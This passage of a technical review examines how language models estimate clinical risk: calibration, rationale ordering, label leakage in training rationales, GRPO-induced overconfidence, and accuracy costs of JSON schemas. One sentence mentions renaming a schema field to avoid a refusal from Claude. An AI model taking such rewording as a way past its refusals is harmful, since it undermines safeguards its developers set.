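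When GPT-5.1 stated its risks after reasoning, its AUROC on P12 was 0.839 and its ECE was 0.085. It was better calibrated than the small model after its first stage of training, which had an ECE of 0.190. On the sepsis benchmark, GPT-5.1's AUROC was only 0.722 and its ECE was 0.161. Only 4% of those patients developed sepsis, so if the errors were all overestimates, the average stated risk was about 20%.

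These results don't show whether GPT-5.1 would have done better or worse without reasoning. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*. They used the ChatGPT website to give GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. The model estimated the risk of death under four prompts. The benchmark was XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, trained on 1,016 other patients from the same cohort. The last column is calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

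| Method | AUROC | Deaths with a risk of at least 0.5 | Survivors with a risk below 0.5 | Deaths among patients with a risk of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.874 | 96.5% | 56.0% | 35% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 89.5% | 64.9% | 39% |
| Examples | 0.861 | 98.8% | 38.0% | 28% |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 89.5% | 67.1% | 40% |
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 58.1% | 95.1% | 75% |

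Asking for reasoning left the ranking of patients almost unchanged and lowered the risk estimates somewhat, but they were still too high. Under the plain prompt, about 237 patients had an estimated risk of at least 0.5. If the estimates had been calibrated, at least half of these patients would have died, but only 83 did. Kuo and colleagues did not test calibration and warn against drawing conclusions about it from thresholds, but these counts are hard to explain unless the estimates were too high. Adding worked examples made the overestimation worse, probably because all of them described patients who had died.

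The risk thresholds that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms were 0.86 for the plain prompt, 0.88 with reasoning and 0.74 with examples and reasoning, compared with about 0.16 for XGBoost. If a ward set its alarm at a fixed risk, rewording the prompt would change the mix of missed deaths and false alarms.

However, the experiment is a weak test of written rationales. The researchers submitted all 435 patients at once, and the model returned the table with one extra column of probabilities, so the instruction to reason did not produce a rationale for each patient.

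Kuo and colleagues also asked the language model to rank the 18 variables by importance, and compared its ranking with the variables' average Shapley contributions in XGBoost. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47, and only the highest was statistically significant, and only just. The language model consistently ranked the patient's best movement response near the top. In XGBoost it came near the bottom, and blood-pressure drugs, eye opening and the pupils' reaction to light contributed most. The two models can rely on different variables, so this mismatch doesn't make the language model's ranking unfaithful. The ranking isn't necessarily poor medicine either, because movement overlaps with eye opening, speech and limb strength, and a trained model that has those may need it less. Only case edits could show whether the ranking describes the language model's own estimates.

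### Learning from rationales written with the answer known

The strongest evidence that the order of rationale and prediction affects accuracy comes from training experiments. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a person would develop dementia within five years. The UK Biobank data covered 8,802 people who did and 33,764 matched controls who did not. Each record listed a person's past diagnoses, test results and habits, with their age at the time. A typical record held 15 of 1,167 possible entries, so the models had to combine many weak clues.

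Su and colleagues trained some models to output only the label, 1 or 0, and others to write a rationale first, either as free text or in numbered steps. A larger model had written the training rationales after seeing both the record and the correct label. The researchers combined the three formats with three training-set sizes, four learning rates, two base models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and seven generation settings, for a total of 504 configurations, and tested each one on the same 853 people.

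| Format | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.504 | 0.849 |
| Free-text rationale, then label | 0.604 | 0.313 | 0.698 |
| Stepwise rationale, then label | 0.592 | 0.306 | 0.693 |

More training data did not close the gap. Increasing the training set from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples raised AUROC by 0.065 for the label-only model, by 0.030 for the free-text model and hardly at all for the stepwise model. Qwen3-8B, the base model with more emphasis on reasoning, did better than the other base model with labels alone but worse with rationales.

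A clinical expert reviewed a sample of the rationales and found them medically sound and true to the records. The difference came from what the models learned from them. The best label-only model gave weight to specific warning signs such as delirium, Parkinson's disease and cerebrovascular disease. The best free-text model also gave weight to signs of general ill health, including disorders of the cornea and duodenal ulcers, and it flagged 86 controls as future cases, compared with 26 for the label-only model. It also missed people with several real risk factors because their records contained no dementia code, although no record could contain one before the diagnosis.

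Su and colleagues then trained models on the same free-text rationales with the label moved in front.

| Order | Qwen2.5-7B: AUROC | AUPRC | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.473 | 0.771 | 0.516 |
| Rationale, then label | 0.738 | 0.390 | 0.676 | 0.404 |
| Label, then rationale | 0.814 | 0.567 | 0.788 | 0.505 |

The answer-first models had none of the performance loss seen in the reasoning-first models. Their AUROC was slightly higher than that of the label-only models, but the difference could be chance because the test set had only about 190 future cases. Learning to write the rationale therefore did not make predictions worse, as long as the prediction did not depend on the rationale.

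The researchers attribute this to training rationales that already contained the answer. In the notation used earlier, the model learned p(y | x, r) from rationales whose author knew y, but in use it has to write r from the record alone. Suppose that every training rationale for a future case ends by calling dementia likely, and every one for a control ends by calling it unlikely. The model can then get every training label right by copying the verdict, without learning anything from the record. If the verdicts it later writes are right for 70% of cases and 70% of controls, copying them gives an AUROC of 0.70, even if the record contains enough information to reach 0.80.

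Risk polarization may have added to the loss. One of the stepwise training rationales concludes that progression to dementia within five years is "therefore supported", the kind of verdict that pushes the probability of an answer token to an extreme. To the extent that the scores came from the label token, moving the label to the front would have removed this problem too, so the reordering test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer could delete the verdicts from the training rationales, but a rationale can reveal the answer without a verdict, through its choice of findings.

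The one-sided rationales in the P12 comparison likewise supported only the outcome that occurred, so the text revealed the label. When every patient has a rationale for each outcome, the presence of the rationales alone doesn't reveal which outcome occurred. TRIAGE's advantage over one-sided training may come as much from avoiding this leak as from balanced deliberation.

Little of this explanation applies to a model that is only prompted, because it has not learned to rely on rationales written for these patients by someone who knew the outcome. When Su and colleagues tried prompting, the mean AUROC was 0.552 when the models gave a probability directly and 0.563 when they reasoned first, so reasoning made little difference. Adding five worked examples with rationales raised the mean AUROC to 0.648. Neurological signs or delirium then appeared in the models' output in 80% of cases, up from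 13%. The gain may not have come from the reasoning, because the examples also showed the models what a final probability should look like, and Su and colleagues did not test examples without rationales. All three AUROCs are far below what training on labels alone achieved.

In a single test on cardiovascular disease, with one model and one training run, labels alone again scored higher than putting the rationale first (0.669 against 0.632), though the gap was smaller than for dementia. The models in both experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn to check a rationale against the record.

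### Visible rationales and hidden thinking

The broadest test of prompting, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), ran 95 models on 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. It compared each model's scores when it gave only an answer with its scores when it first reasoned step by step. With reasoning, 82 models (86.3%) scored lower on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and GPT-4o 3.5. The other 13 models gained at most 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than one.

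Weaker models lost more. All of these models are now old, so today's best models might lose little or nothing, but nobody has rerun the comparison on them at this scale. Losses were also larger where the reasoning was longer, and smaller where it covered more of the medical concepts in the input. In a check on three tasks, one of them predicting death in hospital, GPT-4o's reasoning contained unsupported claims in 7.7% of cases, and the other three models' reasoning did in 23% to 28%. Some of these claims presented a past condition as a current one. If the woman with pneumonia had recovered from heart failure years ago, a rationale that listed it among her present problems could wrongly raise her estimated risk.

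Wu and colleagues also ran several Qwen3 models under each of the two prompts, both with and without hidden thinking. They include this comparison in their full results but say little about it.

| Model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, rationale | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
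| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Thinking raised the scores of all four models when they gave only an answer, and a visible rationale lowered scores whether thinking was on or off. A reasoning model that fills in a JSON reasoning field corresponds to the last column. It has already reasoned before it writes the field, and explaining itself again seems to lower accuracy slightly without adding anything.

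However, these scores combine accuracy on classification tasks with how completely a model extracted facts and how closely its wording matched a reference answer, and none of them measures a risk. On the extraction and wording tasks, a long preamble may lower scores mainly by disrupting the form of the answer.

Benchmarks that do measure risk rarely include a condition without reasoning. In *ClinicRealm* (2024), Zhu, Gao and colleagues encouraged every model to write out its thinking when it predicted outcomes from hospital notes. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.976 for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, and 0.971 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. For readmission within 30 days, it was 0.876 for o3-mini-high and 0.873 for DeepSeek-V3. Training in reasoning evidently made little difference here. An AUROC above 0.97 is suspiciously high for predicting death,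 and the notes may well have described how ill the patient already was. Even so, the best older language model trained on such notes reached only 0.915.

On structured records, Zhu and colleagues found that conventional models with plenty of training data outperformed language models, but the best language models often did better when the conventional ones had only ten patients to learn from. The other results here are consistent with this. XGBoost outperformed GPT-5.3 Instant on brain haemorrhage, and GRU-D outperformed GPT-5.1 by 0.03 in AUROC on P12 and by 0.175 on sepsis.

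### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Thinking that improves answers can still damage calibration. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,050 case reports, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, replying in JSON. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability of each diagnosis in the answer field. Switching on thinking raised the expected calibration error (ECE) in all seven models they tried. The ECE rose from 0.313 to 0.744 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.368 to 0.397 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

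The models also answered much sooner with thinking on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 97% of cases, up from 25%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Much of the rise in ECE may therefore come from answering on less evidence. A well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence to match, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash apparently did to a large extent but Qwen3.8-27B did not. Confidence was taken from answer tokens produced after the thinking, so risk polarization could produce the same pattern. The probability of a diagnosis is also different from a patient's risk of a future event.

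Reinforcement learning, which turns ordinary models into reasoning models, is a plausible cause of overconfidence. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, a model gains nothing by admitting that it is 60% sure. The remedy would seem to be a reward for honest probabilities, but Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that even this can fail. They trained models to state the probability of an event, with the reward

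r = ln(p) if the event happened, and r = ln(1 − p) if it did not

where p is the stated probability. On average, a model earns most by stating the true frequency. Yet with GRPO, a popular training method, their models drifted towards certainty. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one as

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

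and the division causes the trouble. Suppose patients like the woman with pneumonia die 30% of the time, and the model's two sampled responses state risks of 0.2 and 0.4.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.2 | Reward for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies (30%) | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Survives (70%) | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Average | −0.639 | −0.632 |

On average, a guess of 0.4 earns slightly more than a guess of 0.2. Their rewards differ by 0.69 after a death and by only 0.29 after a survival, so the rarer outcome counts for more each time it occurs. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference. After a death, 0.4 scores +1 and 0.2 scores −1, and after a survival the scores are reversed. Since survival is more common, a guess of 0.2 now averages +0.4 and a guess of 0.4 averages −0.4. The same happens with any two guesses, so training pushes the stated risk down towards zero. For events that happen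 more than half the time, it pushes the probability up towards one.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this effect in a simulation. They then trained Qwen3-4B to reason about whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and to state a probability between 1% and 99%. With GRPO, the ECE was 0.292 and the AUROC 0.69. When they removed the division from GRPO, the ECE was 0.036 and the AUROC 0.72, and two other training methods, PPO and RLOO, did equally well. Accuracy at a 50% cut-off was almost the same for all of them, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. The data were biological, not clinical, but the same arithmetic applies to clinical data.

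Jang and colleagues left out the division when they trained TRIAGE. In a test on P12, reinforcement learning cut the ECE from 0.246 to 0.079 with their reward for separating patients, and to 0.087 with a simpler reward based on the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

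## What the JSON requirement does to accuracy

A developer who asks for a JSON rationale wants the model to reason and also to fit its reasoning into named fields. The second demand could lower accuracy even where the first raises it. Researchers measure this format cost, which Lee and colleagues call the format tax, by setting a model the same task in free text and in the required format:

format cost = accuracy in free text − accuracy in the required format

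A developer can request JSON in the prompt without enforcing it, so the cost has two parts:

format cost = (free text − requested) + (requested − enforced)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in free text, 77% when the prompt asks for JSON, and 76% with constrained decoding as well. Asking for JSON lowers accuracy by 3 points, and constrained decoding lowers it by 1 more. A developer could avoid the 1-point drop by turning off constrained decoding and checking the output afterwards, but would need a simpler schema or a separate formatting step to avoid the 3-point drop.

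Researchers disagree about which part is larger. Nearly all of them have measured it on mathematics and logic problems, not on patients.

### A dispute over prompts and parsers

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now old, with several levels of format restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, a looser one asked for JSON, XML or YAML in the prompt, and the loosest had the model answer in free text and then convert its answer. The required output had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Accuracy was generally lower with stricter formats on three reasoning tasks (maths word problems, tracking shuffled objects, and joining the last letters of several words).

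On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning every time, so it answered without a chain of thought. This caused one of the worst results. GPT-4o-mini later did better on that task with a full schema (86.1%) than in JSON mode (76.0%) or free text (83.1%). OpenAI's schemas fix the order of the fields, which may explain part of the advantage over JSON mode. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, free text still scored highest, at 94.6% against 91.7% for the schema.

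Other losses are harder to interpret. When the prompt specified the fields instead of just asking for JSON, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87.0% to 23.4%. But Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of its JSON answers to these problems, which probably account for much of the fall. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 49.3% with almost no parsing errors.

*Say What You Mean* is a reply to Tam and colleagues by Kurt, writing for .txt, the company behind Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding. The company has an interest in the answer, but Kurt found real flaws in the study. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but did not identify the tool or mention JSON or the fields. A worked example for the last-letter task had two names, although every question had four. Tam and colleagues also used a second language model to extract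 the answers. On one set of recorded responses, this gave an accuracy of 57%, while a strict text search gave 35% and a more flexible one gave 61%. The extraction method could therefore affect measured accuracy more than the response format.

Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran the three tasks with Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was 78% with enforcement and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on shuffled objects. These differences are small, and the 4-point difference on last letters is only six of 150 questions.

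The two sides also measured different things. For the last-letters task, Kurt used the same JSON prompt with and without the constraint, and so measured only the effect of enforcement on accuracy. Tam and colleagues changed the prompt and the enforcement together, and sometimes the field order too. Both results could be right if the constraint does not lower accuracy for a well-prompted model, but the format as a whole lowers it a lot for a poorly prompted one.

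Dylan Castillo, a developer, ran further benchmarks because of the dispute. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy on some tasks when it had to produce structured output, but the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less straightforward.

### The request or the enforcement

Lee and colleagues measured the two parts separately in six open models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and four commercial ones. They tested the models on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Their schema again had only a reasoning field and an answer field.

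Requesting a format in the prompt lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 points across JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already had one when the format was only requested. Mean accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 56.4% when JSON was requested and 54.3% when it was enforced.

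Parsing errors inflated the measured accuracy loss in this study too. The extraction software missed correct mathematical answers that the model had written in unfamiliar markup. When the researchers replaced the software with a language-model judge, the average measured loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 points to 6.6.

Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. When the prompt asked for a format, 24.1% of the answers that had been right in free text became wrong. Given the mean accuracies, roughly 15 in every 100 answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. But Lee and colleagues sampled each answer once, with fairly random sampling, so some answers would have changed even without the format request. They did not report how many answers change between two free-text runs.

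The newer commercial models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average when the prompt asked for a format, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. Enforcing JSON lowered their scores little or not at all, and the largest loss was 2 points, for GPT-5.4 nano on GPQA. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had concentrated on JSON.

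Some of the gains came from the reasoning field. In free text, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without writing any reasoning. The JSON format prevented this by requiring text in the field. A required rationale can therefore raise accuracy simply by making the model reason when it would otherwise have guessed.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on running and testing such models, Verma (2026) reports that the loss of accuracy divides the opposite way. Verma ran three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, five times each, with thinking switched off.

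| Model | Free text | JSON requested | Cost of request | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | −4.2 | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | −5.7 | 75.1% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 3.4 | 55.2% | 25.3 |

A negative cost is a gain, so asking for JSON helped two of the three models, and enforcing it hurt all of them.

Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points and that enforcing JSON brought the total drop to 15.6 points. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, its accuracy was 3 points higher with enforced JSON than with free text. Task difficulty could explain the difference, since a distraction is less likely to make a model fail a problem it can solve easily.

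The 25.3-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B is probably not typical of that model. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested the model on GSM8K with enforced JSON and got 79.5%, close to the 80.5% Verma got without enforcement. Le's schema had a reasoning field and an answer field, and responses could run to 8,192 tokens. Constrained decoding therefore does not necessarily reduce this model's accuracy on arithmetic. Something else in Verma's set-up, perhaps the schema, the prompt or the token limit, presumably contributed to the loss.

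Verma describes one such mistake. In a first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text, although it normally gets about 92% of these problems right. Thinking had been left on, and the token limit cut the model off before it reached an answer. This cutoff, rather than the format, caused the large accuracy gap in the comparison.

### How much the schema asks for

A two-field object is about the simplest JSON a developer could request that includes a rationale. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan tested increasingly demanding schemas on 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection. The figures are averages over three runs.

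| Required output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text chain of thought | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with the answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with one reasoning field | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with a list of steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Full nested JSON | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

The full version had fields for understanding the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. Its instructions were 1,774 characters long. A single reasoning field caused essentially no loss of accuracy, but the full version lowered accuracy by at least 14 points for every model in the table.

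Answer-only JSON reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 17%, since it left no room for working. The other two models' accuracy fell little, if at all. The prompt asked for the format but nothing else enforced it, so these two models may have written some working outside the JSON.

Fan also asked for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the long instructions from that of the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7% in prose and 52.5% in full JSON, and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.7% and 34.3%. The long instructions lowered accuracy somewhat on their own, but the nested format lowered it more.

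The JSON requirement lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 36 points from its free-text score of 88.7% in Fan's main experiment, but did not lower it in Lee and colleagues' experiment. The schema explains part of this difference, because Haiku lost no accuracy in Fan's experiment either when the schema had one reasoning field, close to what Lee and colleagues used. The token limit explains most of the rest. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens, and in full JSON Haiku reached that limit before finishing on 49% of the problems. With 8,192 tokens, the limit that Lee and colleagues set, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its free-text score. The difficulty of the problems probably mattered less, because Haiku's free-text accuracy was similar in the two studies, at 88.7% in Fan's and 91.8% in Lee and colleagues'.

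Hospital staff would at least notice this kind of failure. If the limit cut off the JSON about the woman with pneumonia before the probability field, the software would report an error instead of displaying a wrong risk estimate.

The output length limit doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy. None of its answers reached the limit, and quadrupling it raised accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the loss to the model having to track brackets, quotation marks and required fields, which leaves less of its limited capacity for reasoning. The losses grew with larger schemas, which fits this explanation, but Fan could not look inside these closed models to check it.

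Fan also compared the ways in which commercial services deliver JSON, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free-text chain of thought | 60% |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% |
| Full nested JSON, requested in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

The 9-point loss in JSON mode was not statistically significant. The forced function call contained only arguments, which left little room for reasoning. When GPT-4o-mini could choose whether to call the function, it usually answered in text and scored 57%. A developer who forces a call with only a probability field may get the same result as the forced call here, unless the model reasons before the call.

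Stronger models seemed unaffected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% in full JSON and 89.3% in free text. In the table's experiment, Sonnet first scored 93% with the full schema, but when Fan later repeated that condition, it scored 60% and then 63%. Its results for the simpler schemas and free text stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider was running the model. Even if Fan is right, only the answers in the complicated format got worse, so developers who require such a format risk losing accuracy without warning.

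The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.0% in JSON and 96.2% in free text on 133 problems from a mathematics competition, a difference that could be due to chance. With thinking on, the gap shrank to 2.3 points. In Lee and colleagues' open models, the average effect of a format on mathematics and science with thinking on was also small, ranging from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 4, and less than about 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned the format. Many of the newest models think before they answer, so requiring a simple JSON object probably does little harm to their accuracy.

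The effect also depends on the subject. Full JSON raised Haiku's accuracy on law exam questions by 15 points and lowered it on physics questions by 13. Fan suggests that the fields made the model examine each legal option in turn, whereas physics needs an unbroken derivation. Estimating a patient's risk resembles both tasks, because the model has to weigh separate findings, as in law, but may also have to follow a creatinine level through several results. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

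### Valid objects with wrong numbers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, which a clinic might choose to keep its records on site. The main experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and simple generated puzzles. Enforcing a JSON schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The enforced schema had room only for an answer, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the models couldn't write out their reasoning. One of the three models did better with enforcement.

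A second experiment avoids that problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, with the same fields whether or not software enforced them. All the entries were valid in both conditions, but 91.5% were correct without enforcement and 48.0% with it. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries under enforcement, the only error was the meeting's length. For example, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180.

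Both 30 and 180 are valid numbers, so the constraint did not rule out the right one. Perhaps the model was about to write something the schema forbade at that point, such as a quotation mark, and what it wrote instead led to a different number. The constraint may also have altered the text before the number. Either could happen in a probability field. A model that would have written "about 30%" has to produce a bare number instead, and the software will accept both 0.3 and 0.8.

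Verma found the same gap between valid and correct output in larger models that had to choose a function and fill in its arguments. Enforcing the schema made all of Qwen3-8B's calls valid, up from 84.5%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already produced valid calls every time, and their accuracy stayed at about 55% when the schema was enforced. A hospital that monitored only how often the JSON parsed would have seen no problem in any of these systems.

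### The order and names of the fields

Even with a two-field schema, the developer must decide which field comes first and what to call each one. In Su and colleagues' dementia experiments, putting the label first helped models that had been trained on rationales. Tests of models that are only prompted have been less rigorous, and developers ran most of them.

In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024), Castillo asked GPT-4o the same reasoning questions with the reasoning before the answer and with the answer first, running each order three times. The model got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The confidence intervals overlap, but a paired test, which compares results on the same questions, found the difference significant.

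Another developer's post, *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, tested four OpenAI models with the reasoning placed before or after the answer. When the models named the style of a painting, the order changed their accuracy by less than 2 points. In a harder version, they had to convert the style into a number and pick a string with that many letters plus two. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 10.2% with the reasoning first and 3.9% with the answer first. The order changed each of the other three models' accuracy by less than 2 points, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the answer first.

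The two posts are compatible if order matters mainly when a model has to work through several steps. Recognising a painting's style takes little written reasoning, and even perfect reasoning would not help a model that had misjudged the painting. All of these models are old, and order probably matters less for a current model with hidden thinking.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison with two 7-billion-parameter models that read images. The prompts differed only in whether the JSON field for the rationale or the one for the answer came first. On the harder questions about everyday photographs, Qwen2.5-VL did better with the rationale first (80.0% against 75.7%) and LLaVA-1.5 did better with the answer first (75.7% against 65.7%), though there were only 70 of these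 questions.

A test with pairs of similar images is more informative. Qwen2.5-VL had to match a caption to one of two images.

| Correct image | Rationale first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Second | 55.5% | 82.5% |
| Average | 63.5% | 62.5% |

Changing the order moved accuracy by almost 30 points in each row but only 1 point on average. It mostly changed which image the model chose more often and had little effect on how well it could tell the images apart. A risk model could similarly predict death more often for everyone when the rationale comes first, and a developer who looked only at patients who died would mistake this for an improvement.

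Liang and colleagues also found more formatting errors when the rationale came first, including answers that matched none of the options. Training on examples removed most of these errors.

The name of a field can affect the answer because the model reads it before writing the contents. Le compared the neutral name "steps" with a full-sentence instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning, keeping the fields, their order and the enforcement the same. When the instruction replaced "steps" only in the enforced schema, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, but Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%.

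Part of the harm may have come from a mismatch between the schema and the prompt, which still described a field called "steps". When both used the long name, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5%, and six of the seven models did better than with the neutral name. Many of the effects on a harder set of problems were too small to distinguish from chance. A developer who renames "reasoning" to "explanation" to avoid a refusal from Claude may therefore change the risk estimates, and should test the new schema on the same patients.

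### Reasoning freely and converting afterwards

If the JSON format interferes with reasoning, the model can answer in free text and a second pass can convert the answer to JSON. Tam and colleagues found that accuracy after conversion was nearly identical to free-text accuracy, apart from a few errors that Llama 3 8B introduced. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a second pass significantly improved accuracy over direct formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Fan got much of the benefit within one response by telling the model to think first and format later. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text.

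A second pass means another call to the model, a longer wait and roughly twice as many tokens. It also changes what the rationale is. Call the free reasoning r, the answer y, and the rationale in the converted JSON r′. If the second pass copies the answer faithfully, then

p(r, y, r′ | x) = p(r, y | x) · p(r′ | x, r, y)

The answer does not depend on r′, the rationale the clinician will read, even if the reasoning field comes first in the JSON. For the woman with pneumonia, the first pass might say that she lives in a nursing home and is probably frail, which raises her risk. The second pass might keep only her blood pressure, lactate and creatinine. The estimate would stay at 0.32, but the rationale would omit her probable frailty, which had influenced it.

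The published tests scored the answers after conversion but did not check whether the reasons were preserved. This is concerning because Young found that models mentioned hints far more often in their thinking than in their visible answers, and they could leave out more during conversion.

The second pass may also change the answer. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's converted answers on GPQA were on average 7 points more accurate than its free-text answers. Copying can't make an answer more accurate, so either the scoring missed some correct answers in the free text, or the second pass, which also had the task in its prompt, solved some of the problems again. If it solved them again, neither the original reasoning nor the converted version necessarily explains the final answer.

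Ordinary code can do the conversion instead. Ray used a program to repackage the calendar entries that the small model had written without enforcement, and accuracy stayed at 91.5%. For a risk estimate, the program could store the free text unchanged in the reasoning field and copy the number from a fixed last line. The rationale would then be the text that the model wrote before its estimate. That text might be long and untidy, and a clinician might prefer a summary, which the developer could label as such and keep beside the original. The developer can't keep the original if the provider withholds the model's thinking.

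### Clinical text

*Let Me Speak Freely?* includes a medical classification task, DDXPlus, in which the model reads a patient's profile and chooses among 49 diseases. JSON mode helped Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably on this task and did about as well as free text or better on the other classification tasks. Tam and colleagues think that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one. A free-text response can shift between diagnoses or name one that is not on the list. A probability field offers less of this benefit because it allows nearly any number between 0 and 1.

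Schemas also matter when a model extracts findings from notes and a separate formula adds them up. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano fill in the same schema from hospital discharge summaries in the MIMIC-IV database. The schema included 17 fields, such as whether the patient had cognitive impairment, that could be marked yes, no or not documented. One prompt described the schema in prose, another asked for quoted evidence first, and a third presented the schema as a questionnaire.

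Murin measured how well the prompts agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two prompts give the same value for 90% of notes but would be expected to match on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. The median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one, so the larger model was no more consistent overall.

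Most of the disagreement was between "no" and "not documented", and it largely disappeared when Murin merged the two. The models mostly agreed on whether a finding was present, but not on whether the notes had ruled it out or never mentioned it. Confusion, for example, adds a point to the CURB-65 score, but suppose the notes on the woman with pneumonia don't mention it. The disagreement is harmless if the software gives no points for either value. But if a nurse checks for confusion only when the value is "not documented", whether that check happens depends on how the model's prompt is worded.

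The main reason for admission, which the model chose from 47 categories, was less stable. It changed for about one note in eight when the prompt changed, and for nearly half when the model changed. Murin had no correct answers for comparison, so these figures describe consistency, not accuracy. All the extractions were structured, so they don't show what the models would have reported in free text. Because Murin merged the values afterwards, a model offered only yes and no might also have answered differently.

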